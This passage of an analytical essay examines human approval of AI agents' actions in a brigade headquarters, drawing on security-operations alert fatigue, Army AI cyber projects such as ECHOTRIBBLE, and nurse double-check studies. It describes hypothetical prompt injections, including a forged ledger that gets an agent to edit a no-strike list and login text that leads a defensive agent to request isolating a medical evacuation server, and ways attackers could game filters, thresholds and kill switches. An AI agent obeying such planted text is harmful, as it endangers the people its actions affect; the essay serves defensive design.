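People still approve some harmful actions when the description is true and readable. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, some dangerous requests were recognisable from the action alone, for instance because the user had prohibited that recipient. Participants who saw the clearest prompt, which also repeated the user's instructions, approved 7 of 40 such requests.

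A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In the third, a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This could do harm at an approval gate, because a confident operator has less reason to telephone anyone.

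Software that can work out an action's consequences can sometimes block the action without asking an operator. In a separate test without human approvers, Hossain and colleagues let their software block any action that appeared to break the user's instructions or whose effects it could not establish. The share of cases in which one agent did something harmful fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This works when somebody has stated what the agent must not do, but the brigade agent's job includes correcting the no-strike list, so it cannot simply be forbidden to change the list.

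Suppose the brigade adopts all of these remedies. Trusted software on a separate screen displays the clinic's name, both grid references and the source of the change, which is a captured ledger. The operator reads every word, and the approval covers exactly this edit. The screen accurately shows what the agent proposes, and the ledger does contain a report that the clinic has moved. But the report is false, and inspecting the action cannot reveal that. A map would show the ammunition depot at the new location, but the enemy could instead choose an empty warehouse and move the ammunition there a week later.

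The operator therefore needs independent evidence about the clinic as well as an independent view of the action. A call to civil affairs provides that evidence if the operator takes the number from the brigade's own directory, since the ledger could list a false one. A second captured document that reports the same move adds little if the enemy planted both. The brigade's database can also mislead. If the agent has already filed a summary of the ledger there, an operator who searches for the clinic will find the move in a trusted record and may count one enemy claim as two sources.

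## Security operations centers: alert overload and approval of cyber responses

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. Its analysts often need information from outside an alert to tell whether it matters, as with the telephone call to civil affairs, and many receive more alerts than they can check. Military networks have such teams too, and the US Army wants AI agents to take over part of their work.

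### From alert to containment

Detection tools on the network and individual computers issue an alert when activity matches a known attack pattern or looks unusual. Central software collects the alerts and combines related ones into an alarm. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe how analysts usually divide the rest of the work. Tier 1 analysts do triage, deciding whether an alarm deserves investigation. Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and examine the evidence they leave.

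If the attack is real, someone has to contain it, for instance by isolating the infected machine, blocking traffic to an outside address or disabling a stolen account. Each of these steps can also stop legitimate work. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that most SOCs avoid any automatic decision that could disrupt the business, because they don't trust tools that raise so many false alarms. Containment therefore goes through an approval gate, with a person deciding on each step.

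That person may work for another company. A lead analyst at a firm that monitors networks under contract told Alahmadi and colleagues that the firm only notifies its customers, who then decide what to do. In-house teams can be quicker. The security chief at a defence company described an analyst who turns round and asks the manager three feet away.

### One analyst's 99%

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The 99% figure in their paper's title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, not from a measurement. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them.

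Most of these alarms were not tool errors either. Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, raised when no security event has occurred, from benign triggers, where the tool detects what it was built to detect but the cause is harmless or the organisation has accepted it. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that knowingly runs outdated Java. The two categories can be hard to tell apart. One customer apparently sold fold-down tables, and every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for the database command of the same name.

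False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it can't eliminate benign triggers unless it also accounts for what the organisation tolerates. This difference may also explain why practitioners can complain about false positives and still think well of their tools. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, but they were evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems are inadequate.

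Later researchers have nonetheless treated the 99% figure as a finding. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) write in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* that studies show up to 99% of SOC alerts can be false positives, but elsewhere in the paper they put the share at up to 80%.

Other estimates of how many alerts are real vary widely. One participant in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large site that linked about one in 10,000 daily alerts to true attacks. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the survey participants estimated from alerts they had processed, while the site's figure covers every alert the tools produced.

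### Alerts that nobody investigates

Nine of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Others, at large enterprises, reported more than 100,000 a day and fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts each spent eight hours a day only reading alerts, they would have less than six seconds for each alert. In practice, analysts don't read every alert, because the central software combines many into one alarm and raises no alarm for others.

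More recent figures are harder to interpret. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, which would leave about 1,480 that someone looked at. They don't explain whether the ignored alerts include those that teams had deliberately ranked as unimportant. Many such figures come from vendors. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, for example, reports on a survey by Vectra, which sells threat detection software, in which practitioners blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Ndichu and colleagues (2026) also rely on industry reports when they describe high alert volumes and growing backlogs.

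Ndichu and colleagues define a SOC as having alert fatigue when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the SOC can tolerate: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of all alerts that get no decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. The drop in accuracy most closely matches the decline among Anthropic's testers as prompts accumulated.

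Ndichu and colleagues write that overloaded analysts also take shortcuts, including blanket suppression (in which a rule silences a whole class of alerts), skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tools' severity scores. They attribute this to a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues. Blanket suppression may well be common, but the study's main text doesn't report it. The study found that 47% of survey participants processed alerts according to severity. It also describes analysts adjusting rules to remove noise, which is ordinary maintenance, and one analyst explained that the "drop table" rule had to stay on despite its faults.

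### The alarm at Target

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' credit card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought a few months earlier detected the software and raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

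Both routes to containment therefore failed after detection had succeeded. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but they don't establish why the team did nothing. Judging the team fairly would also require knowing how many equally serious alarms it had received that month and rightly set aside.

Passing an alarm to another team can also move the overload to that team. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts who monitor customers' networks are afraid not to report something, so they report a great deal to be safe. The people who receive these reports then have a longer queue, which includes cases the sender doubted. Some SOCs push analysts to report less by judging them on how many cases they close.

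### Judging an alarm and approving an action

An analyst doing triage decides whether an attack is happening, while an operator at an approval gate decides whether an action may go ahead. When they are tired, the easiest choice for the analyst is to close the alarm, and for the operator it is to click "approve". Either choice may let an attacker continue.

Too many requests at the brigade's gate would also probably lead to hasty approvals rather than unanswered prompts. The network keeps running when an analyst ignores an alarm, so nobody may notice until the damage appears, but an unanswered approval request holds up the agent and whoever is waiting for it, which gives the operator a reason to answer quickly. A figure such as 67% of alerts ignored therefore can't be converted into a catch rate.

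The need for knowledge that the screen doesn't show does carry over. In one case from the interviews, analysts investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company until they found out that the customer had recently bought that company. In another, a flood of unusual traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the SOC. The analysts couldn't have found either explanation in the alarm itself, just as an operator can't tell from the clinic's grid reference whether the clinic has moved.

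Military secrecy can make such knowledge harder to get. An engineer at a SOC with government customers said that analysts may never see a customer's network diagrams because the diagrams are classified. Without a diagram, an operator can't easily tell whether an agent is proposing to isolate a spare laptop or the server that a headquarters depends on.

### What waiting for approval costs

The Army's main argument for automatic responses is speed. Breaking Defense describes an exercise in which the Army gave technology companies a scenario set in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks in repeated waves, adapting to each defence. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said the attacks were arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up with. That speed was a premise of the exercise, not a measurement of how fast real attackers move.

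Measured response times suggest that approval is often a small part of the delay. Mohsin and colleagues cite IBM research which found that organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a data breach and another 73 to contain it. When an intruder has been inside for 204 days, taking ten more minutes to approve isolating a machine makes little difference. Those minutes could matter a great deal if a tool detects the intruder immediately and the intruder can reach the next machine within a few minutes.

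A request may also spend longer in the queue than the operator spends reading it. If the brigade's operator spends 96 seconds on each request, one that arrives behind ten others waits 16 minutes. The headquarters can move containment requests to the front of the queue, but an attacker who can provoke many of them could then delay all other requests.

Isolating a healthy machine also does damage, which an approval gate can prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra damage that an intruder does while the request waits, and *B* the damage from isolating a healthy machine. Suppose the operator refuses a share *r* of wrong isolations and approves all the right ones. On average, the gate prevents *r*(1 − *p*)*B* of damage per alarm and adds *pD*, so it reduces total damage if *D*/*B* is less than *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table gives this limit for an operator who refuses every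 wrong isolation and for one who refuses 14%, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command.

| Share of alarms that are real | Limit on *D*/*B* if the operator refuses every wrong isolation | Limit if the operator refuses 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 (one survey participant) | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 (another survey participant) | 99 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 (all alerts at one site) | 9,999 | 1,400 |

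If nearly all alarms are harmless, even an inattentive operator is worth waiting for, since automatic isolation would constantly cut off healthy machines. If a quarter of alarms are real and the two kinds of damage are equal, a careful operator is still worth the wait, but an inattentive one is not, because they would delay the right isolations and approve most of the wrong ones.

These averages hold only if wrong isolations are accidental. An enemy can cause them on purpose, and would choose the most valuable machine at the worst moment. Suppose the brigade also has an agent that defends its network by reading activity logs. An enemy tries to log in and, in place of a user name, types a notice that the medical evacuation server is infected and needs isolating. The login fails, but the log records the text and the agent reads it. The operator then sees a prompt to isolate an infected server.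 Approving it would isolate the server as the enemy intended, but refusing a genuine request of the same kind would leave an intruder in place.

One safeguard is to look for a second source. A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that no single source is much use alone, and that agreement between tools gives more confidence. As with Bybit's three signers, this helps only if the sources are independent, because two tools that both read the forged log entry would agree.

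### AI that screens the alarms

SOCs increasingly use software to sort alerts before a person sees them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI that filters alerts, ranks them, combines them into a picture of an attack, or helps analysts interpret them.

Filtering can greatly increase the share of real alerts among those an analyst sees. If 100 of a million alerts are real, the proportion at the site mentioned above, a hypothetical filter that discards 99% of the harmless alerts and 5% of the real ones would leave about 10,000. One in 106 of those would be real, compared with one in 10,000 before filtering. But no person would see the five real alerts that were discarded, and an attacker who learns what the filter discards can try to disguise an attack so that its alerts are discarded too.

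Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the studies tested their systems in working SOCs, and they list resistance to deliberate attack among the persistent gaps. Their recommended measures for future studies include how accurately a system ranks alerts, how often it invents facts, how much time it saves and how well it withstands prompt injection. None of these measures shows how often analysts reject a wrong recommendation, which is the number that matters most for an approval gate.

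Evidence on that question therefore has to come mostly from other work. The students in Skitka's flying task followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations. SOC analysts have more reason to distrust their tools, which are so often wrong. In the 2022 survey, only two of the 20 practitioners used tools based on machine learning, and one interviewee expected such tools to raise many false alarms because people's behavior varies from day to day.

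Language models may weaken this suspicion. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distrusted alarms that came without a reason. One had no "high respect" for tools that gave only a vague one-sentence description and did not reveal their logic. A language model can write a clear and specific explanation for every alarm, including the ones it gets wrong, so analysts can no longer treat a missing explanation as a sign to be careful. If the explanation draws on a log that an intruder has written to, the intruder can also influence what the analyst reads.

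Mohsin and colleagues tested a language-model assistant in a simulated network and report less work for analysts and better-calibrated trust. A simulation like this would also be a good way to test how analysts respond when someone deliberately causes the assistant to give wrong output.

### Army Cyber Command and ECHOTRIBBLE

Defensive agents work on networks that their operators control. But Army Cyber Command wants agents that would move through an adversary's network by themselves, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, published by The Intercept on October 19. In documents for possible contractors, the command describes the project, ECHOTRIBBLE, as focused mainly on offensive missions, in which the agents would "neutralize" targets, for instance by disabling or deleting them.

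*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a public event page that requires the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight". Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, adds that the Army could program "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, and that the software should be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". None of these accounts mentions a person approving individual actions. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

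Even with minimal oversight, an officer might still approve each mission or target before launch, but the design would make it hard to approve individual actions. The agents are meant to reach air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks, so an agent there might have no way to send an approval prompt. They are also supposed to report back as little as possible to avoid detection. The predefined triggers would then have to replace the operator's approval, much like authority that a commander delegates in advance.

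Approving a target leaves the agent's route to it undecided. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had based its operations there, and take the utility down too. Prompt injection is another danger, because these agents would encounter files, device names and messages that an adversary can write throughout their missions. If planted text redirected an agent, no operator would receive a request that they could refuse.

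ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan in October. According to Stanciuc, 65 companies submitted proposals, five gave presentations, and one was chosen on October 8, but the contract was still to come. In slides from June, a prototype was planned for around November 23, about six months after the start of work, so that date looks optimistic.

The same command describes its present agents differently. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that humans were responsible for all risk and that no agents had been turned loose. By then, seventeen teams of agents were searching the military's network every day. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quotes Eubank as saying in October that "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop".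 The ECHOTRIBBLE documents concern a future tool, so these statements don't contradict them.

A system can have a "human in the loop" without a person approving each action. Ceder writes that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. Eubank said that an agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, a daily check would cover about three months of one person's work.

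Military personnel watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of those tasks the agents may do unsupervised. This is a sensible way to find agents that make ordinary mistakes, but it is a weaker test for hijacking, because an agent can do a task correctly for months and then fail the first time it reads hostile instructions.

### Keeping people for a few decisions

Defenders reasonably reply that people don't need to approve every action. Software can filter the alarms and take small, reversible steps immediately, so that people have time for the few decisions that need them. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and choose the level for each task based on its complexity, its risk and how trustworthy the AI has proved.

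The Army wants a similar system for defence, called Project Griffin. It would automatically isolate machines or block malicious traffic when suspicious behaviour meets set thresholds, and keep a record of every action, according to IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reports that administrators must also be able to adjust how confident the system has to be for each level of response, reverse its commands with an "undo" function, and use a "master kill switch" to stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.

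If an operator is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, an approval gate keeps every pending action blocked, while a kill switch lets every pending action go ahead. An enemy would therefore have good reason to keep the operator busy.

There is some support for reserving human attention. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they respect alarms from rules they have written for their own network and which combine several sources, and their SOCs expect them to react to these alarms immediately. The table above also supports automatic action where alarms are reliable and a wrong block is easy to reverse. An undo function helps by lowering *B*. Temporary firewall blocks, one of the seven kinds of command planned for Project Griffin, seem well suited to automatic action.

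Giving operators fewer decisions does not guarantee that they will make better ones. In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer prompts did not refuse more of the overreaching actions than people who got more prompts. An attacker can also exploit the thresholds that trigger a response, either by staying just below them or by planting enough false evidence to exceed them. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber programs, told an audience that having many vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before.

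An undo function also has to work on the equipment the Army has. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* lists legacy systems and uneven modernization among the problems that companies had to address. Reversing a command also doesn't undo what happened while it was in effect. If the brigade's defensive agent isolates the medical evacuation server and an operator reconnects it ten minutes later, a request for a helicopter may have gone unanswered in the meantime.

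The brigade could therefore decide which actions need approval based on what they would cut off, as well as on how confident the agent is. The agent could isolate an ordinary laptop at once, but would need approval to isolate any machine on a short list that includes the evacuation server. That list would need the same protection as the no-strike list, because an enemy who got the server removed from it could then have the server cut off without approval.

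## Double checks of medication by two nurses

A headquarters that requires approval for only a few actions has time to check each one properly. Hospitals have tried this with dangerous drugs for decades. A policy typically names drugs such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, and requires a second nurse to check the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives it. Children's hospitals often apply the rule to most drugs, because staff have to calculate doses from each child's weight and children tolerate mistakes less well. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. The practice then spread around the world before anyone had tested on real wards whether it reduced errors.

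One nurse prepares a dose and a second must agree before the patient receives it, roughly as an operator must approve an agent's action before it goes ahead. Researchers can compare the dose a patient received with the dose the doctor ordered, so they know more about how well this kind of approval works than about most other kinds.

### One dose checked in two ways

In an independent check, the second person works from the original source without seeing the first answer, whereas in a primed check they see or hear the first answer and are asked to confirm it. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, gives an example of priming in which a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

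Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic gentamicin at 7 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg, and the vial contains 40 mg per millilitre. The right dose is 7 × 12 = 84 mg, and the right volume is 84 / 40 = 2.1 mL. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, calculates 147 mg, and draws up 3.7 mL.

If the first nurse then says "Gentamicin, 147 milligrams, 3.7 millilitres, all right?", the second nurse may look at the vial, divide 147 by 40, see that the syringe is filled to 3.7, and agree. The second nurse has done these checks correctly, but they cannot reveal the mistake because the first nurse made it in working out the 147 mg dose. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates 84 mg and 2.1 mL from the order and the chart, and only then looks at the syringe.

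### What nurses did with 5,140 doses

In 2016, Johanna Westbrook's team watched nurses carry out these checks at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts.

Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and gave detailed instructions for doing one, including a flow chart. Nurses did a fully independent check on 36 of these doses (1.0%), a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none on the other 231 (6.5%). An auditor who looked only at whether a second nurse took part would have found high compliance.

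The checks made no measurable difference. Doses with a completed double check had 72 errors per 100, and the rest had 71. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Errors in double-checked doses were no less serious than errors in the rest.

The study could still have missed a modest benefit. Only 231 doses went without a completed check, and some of those had a partial one. The researchers also counted any departure, except in timing, from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules, so their error total probably includes small lapses that the second nurse wasn't looking for. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence helps.

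Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs. These averages exclude the first nurse's time and any time spent finding a colleague. Across the hospital, it came to about 133 nurse-hours a day.

### Checks that nobody required

The same study also contains a result that favours double checks. Policy left the check optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs, and nurses chose to have one for 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Their adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were less serious. Wrong-dose errors accounted for most of the difference.

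Selection could explain this. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check in the evening and when they weren't multitasking. A nurse with time to find a colleague probably also has time to read the label. The statistical model adjusted for multitasking and other recorded differences, but not for how careful a nurse was or how calm the ward was at that moment. Selection could also hide some of the benefit. Nurses with under two years' experience asked more often, presumably because they were less sure of themselves, and if their doses were also more prone to error, the true benefit is larger than it looks.

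Independence can't be the reason, since only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something specific to check. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned English trial based on a similar idea. The plan is to make a single check the default in six hospital services, and to encourage newly qualified and temporary nurses to prepare the drug themselves and discuss one specific element, such as a hard calculation, with a colleague.

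The brigade could likewise let an operator send any request to a colleague with a question. That would help with honest mistakes that look odd. But a competent attacker will try to write a request that raises no doubts, so the brigade couldn't rely on operators to pick out requests from hijacked agents for a second look.

### The rest of the evidence

Other studies of real wards are inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether the checks reduced harm to patients, and only three explained how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

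An older comparison did favour the second nurse. As Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, report it, there were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. That is a reduction of 29%, but it amounts to one error avoided in about 1,160 doses, and the original researchers themselves doubted that it mattered clinically. At 6.4 minutes a check, the second nurse would spend about 124 hours for each error avoided. (The Sydney team counted hundreds of times as many errors per dose, so the two studies must have meant very different things by the word.)

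Westbrook also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks of high-risk drugs. Among 4,417 children treated over 40 months, errors, lengths of stay and deaths did not increase. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed industries outside medicine where mistakes have serious consequences. According to Fylan and colleagues, it found that two people checking were no better at detecting errors than one.

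ISMP disagrees with the sceptics. It cites studies in which independent checks caught 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. In one of those studies, from 2001, researchers planted the errors, and the catch rate did not fall with workload or time on shift. A 95% catch rate is much better than the coding testers' 5% after 50 prompts. But both 95% figures come from pharmacy work, where checking is a large part of the job and the checker can compare a finished product with a written order. Even ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few carefully chosen tasks, because staff don't do the checks properly when they have too many.

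### Trials with planted errors

Simulations come closer to measuring a catch rate, because the researchers know which doses are wrong. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned emergency and intensive care nurses to check alone or in pairs. Westbrook's team published another trial in March 2026, the first to compare independent double checks with single checks. Its 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, gave 1,160 simulated doses with 640 chances to detect an error, and each pair worked under both conditions.

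| Trial | Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues | Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Douglass and colleagues | Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Westbrook's team, all nurses | Mixed | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| The same, five or more years' experience | Mixed | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| The same, under five years' experience | Mixed | 73.0% | 67.0% |

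Whether a double check catches an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the number of checkers. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading its label, but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose. Nurses also catch more errors when they are told exactly what to look for. ISMP describes a 2010 simulation in which the second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist, and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identifiers.

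In the 2026 trial, a nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently missed 22%. If one nurse's misses had been unrelated to the other's, the pair would have missed only about 11% (0.337²). Some errors were probably hard for everyone to catch, like the commands that both the human testers and the automated reviewer let through. Nurses also tried less hard when they knew that a colleague would check too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

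Because the planted errors were so common, these rates are probably higher than those on a real ward. Rates at an approval gate where one request in 600 is hijacked would probably be lower still.

Even in a simulation, staff may not do the check they have been taught. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) had 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors in Lausanne prepare morphine for a mannequin. The participants' department requires independent double checks for opioids, and the trainers had just explained the aims of the exercise. The pairs noticed 60% of wrong-patient errors, 63% of expired drugs, 55% of documented allergies, and 55% of wrong strengths or forms. Half of the pairs completed no more than one of the seven steps in a proper double check, and only 29% looked at both the original prescription and the drug during the check.

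### Why the second check weakens

Hearing the first person's answer changes what the second person looks for. ISMP warns that checkers tend to see what they expect, and that they stop looking once the first details seem right. An operator who reads "Correct clinic grid reference" has been told that the old reference was wrong before looking at either reference.

A second check also lets each person rely on the other. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Nearly all (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and 49% agreed that a double check shares the responsibility. Only 15% admitted to relying too much on the second person, but 30% had seen colleagues do so. Most (86%) believed that double checks could catch an individual's errors, though 28% said that in everyday practice the check was often a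 superficial routine.

Differences in rank also interfere with double checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. An agent has no rank, but an operator who has seen it get hundreds of requests right may defer to it in a similar way. A planted claim that civil affairs has confirmed the change also carries the authority of a real office.

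The most common reasons for skipping a double check in Zhao and colleagues' review were more practical: interruptions, too much work, no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the drug didn't need one. Nurses were especially likely to skip the most demanding part. In one British children's hospital, they did most steps of the double check more than 90% of the time, but calculated the dose independently only 30% of the time.

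*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) used video to study 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses in simulated emergencies, under extreme time pressure. The teams gave 180 doses, and 52 (29%) reached the patient with an error. Staff later noticed two of the errors. In the worst case, the doctors had ordered 32 mg of an anaesthetic, but a nurse read the 160 mg written for a different drug on the line above. The team gave that amount twice, ten times the intended total. Checking only that the syringe held 160 mg would not have caught the error.

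More instruction doesn't necessarily lead nurses to double-check more often. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal unit in Malaysia that gave its nurses lectures, feedback, posters and a written procedure. A year after the first observations, the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked had fallen from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers there attributed the drop to a shortage of available colleagues and nurses' reluctance to interrupt them. By contrast, an American imaging service added a two-person check of infusion pumps to the pause staff already took before each procedure. Use of the check rose from zero to 90%, and it caught four programming errors without meaningful delays.

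### When the signature is what counts

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) shows how a check can become a formality without anyone deciding to abandon it. One researcher, a children's pharmacist, observed three hospital wards in the north of England for 230 hours. The rules required two registered nurses to sign for most drugs. There were rarely enough people or time for two independent checks, so nurses talked each other through the preparation, and both signed. One nurse described a colleague holding up a bottle and naming the drug and the amount, after which "the other person just says, yes or no."

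Sutherland and colleagues call the process "performative at best". One nurse had given the same child the same dose for three shifts and saw no point in starting the check again each time, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is sensible when nobody has changed the dose, but it would be a poor way to judge a no-strike list that an agent can edit between shifts.

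A headquarters that counts approvals, or requires two of them, could end up with a log that, like the hospital's charts, shows two names beside every change but not whether either person checked the source.

### Asking for the answer before showing it

An ordinary approval prompt is a primed check, because the operator sees the agent's proposal before confirming it. To make the check independent, the software would have to hide the proposal until the operator has worked out the answer from the original order. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar design for nurses, in which each nurse enters their own calculation and the system flags any difference.

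Suppose a commander orders the staff agent to send a casualty list to the field hospital, but the agent has been hijacked and addresses the list to someone else. The operator first sees only the order and is asked who should receive the list. They pick the field hospital from the brigade's directory. Software outside the agent's control then compares the directory's address with the one in the pending message, and holds the message if they differ. The operator doesn't have to spot the wrong address themselves. They also can't approve by reflex, because they see no proposal until they have answered. The same method works for the amount of a payment or the set of files that an order says to delete.

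The question has to come from fixed software too. If the agent wrote it, a hijacked agent could put the answer in it.

The clinic's location is harder to check because no order states it, so the operator has to call someone who knows. If the operator asks "Can you confirm that the clinic has moved to this grid reference?", the call becomes another primed check, and a busy civil affairs officer may simply say yes. Asking "Where is the clinic?" avoids this because the officer has to supply the location. The operator enters the reply, and the software blocks the change because the reply doesn't match the agent's new coordinates.

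The evidence for this design is indirect. The 2026 trial compared independent checks with single checks, not with primed ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a review by Koyama and colleagues when they write that independent checks have detected more dosing errors than primed ones. But they also note that none of the studies in that review analysed error rates separately for the two kinds. The case for independence rests mostly on the logic of the gentamicin example, which seems sound, and on the modest gains in the trial.

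Software has a clear advantage over a hospital policy because it can withhold the first answer every time. Nurses were supposed to keep that answer to themselves but hardly ever did. Operators under pressure would still look for shortcuts, and the most tempting would be to ask the agent where the clinic is and copy its reply into the box. The agent should therefore not be able to answer on that screen.

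### What it would cost the brigade

The nurses' 6.4 minutes is a reasonable first guess for how long an operator would need to derive an answer from the source. At that rate, the brigade's 600 requests would take 64 hours, but its two operators have only 16 hours between them, so they could do this for only some requests. If they spent one minute instead of 96 seconds on each of the others, they would have time to derive answers for the following numbers of requests.

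| Time for each independent check | Most that two operators could do in a shift | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (choosing a recipient named in an order) | 360 | 60% |
| 5 minutes (looking up imagery and records) | 90 | 15% |
| 6.4 minutes (the nurses' average) | 66 | 11% |
| 10 minutes (a call that takes time to connect) | 40 | 7% |

These limits assume no breaks and an even flow of work, so the brigade should plan to stay well below them. Twenty checks of ten minutes each would be comfortable and leave about 79 seconds for each of the other requests.

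The first actions to double-check would be changes to the no-strike list, followed by messages that send sensitive data outside the headquarters, payments, and the permanent deletion of records. All of these are hard to undo, can usually wait ten minutes, and have an answer that a person can work out without the agent. Spelling corrections don't justify the time. Long technical commands don't suit the method, because an operator can work out which jobs to cancel but would rarely write the same command as the agent. Containing an intruder may be too urgent to wait.

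Operators will sometimes derive the wrong answer themselves. If they do so in 5% of a shift's 66 checks, about three legitimate requests will be held for a second look. That is tolerable compared with the 18 false refusals calculated earlier for ordinary prompts, although those came from all 600 requests rather than 66.

### Accidents and chosen errors

Drug errors are accidents, unlike attacks. A nurse who swaps two digits does so at random, so a colleague who does the calculation separately is unlikely to swap the same two. ISMP calls such a slip an endogenous error, because it arises within one person. An exogenous error has an outside cause, such as a confusing label. Double checks catch fewer of these, even when they are independent, because the same thing can mislead both people. If a clerk had written 21 kg on the child's chart, both nurses would have calculated 147 mg and agreed.

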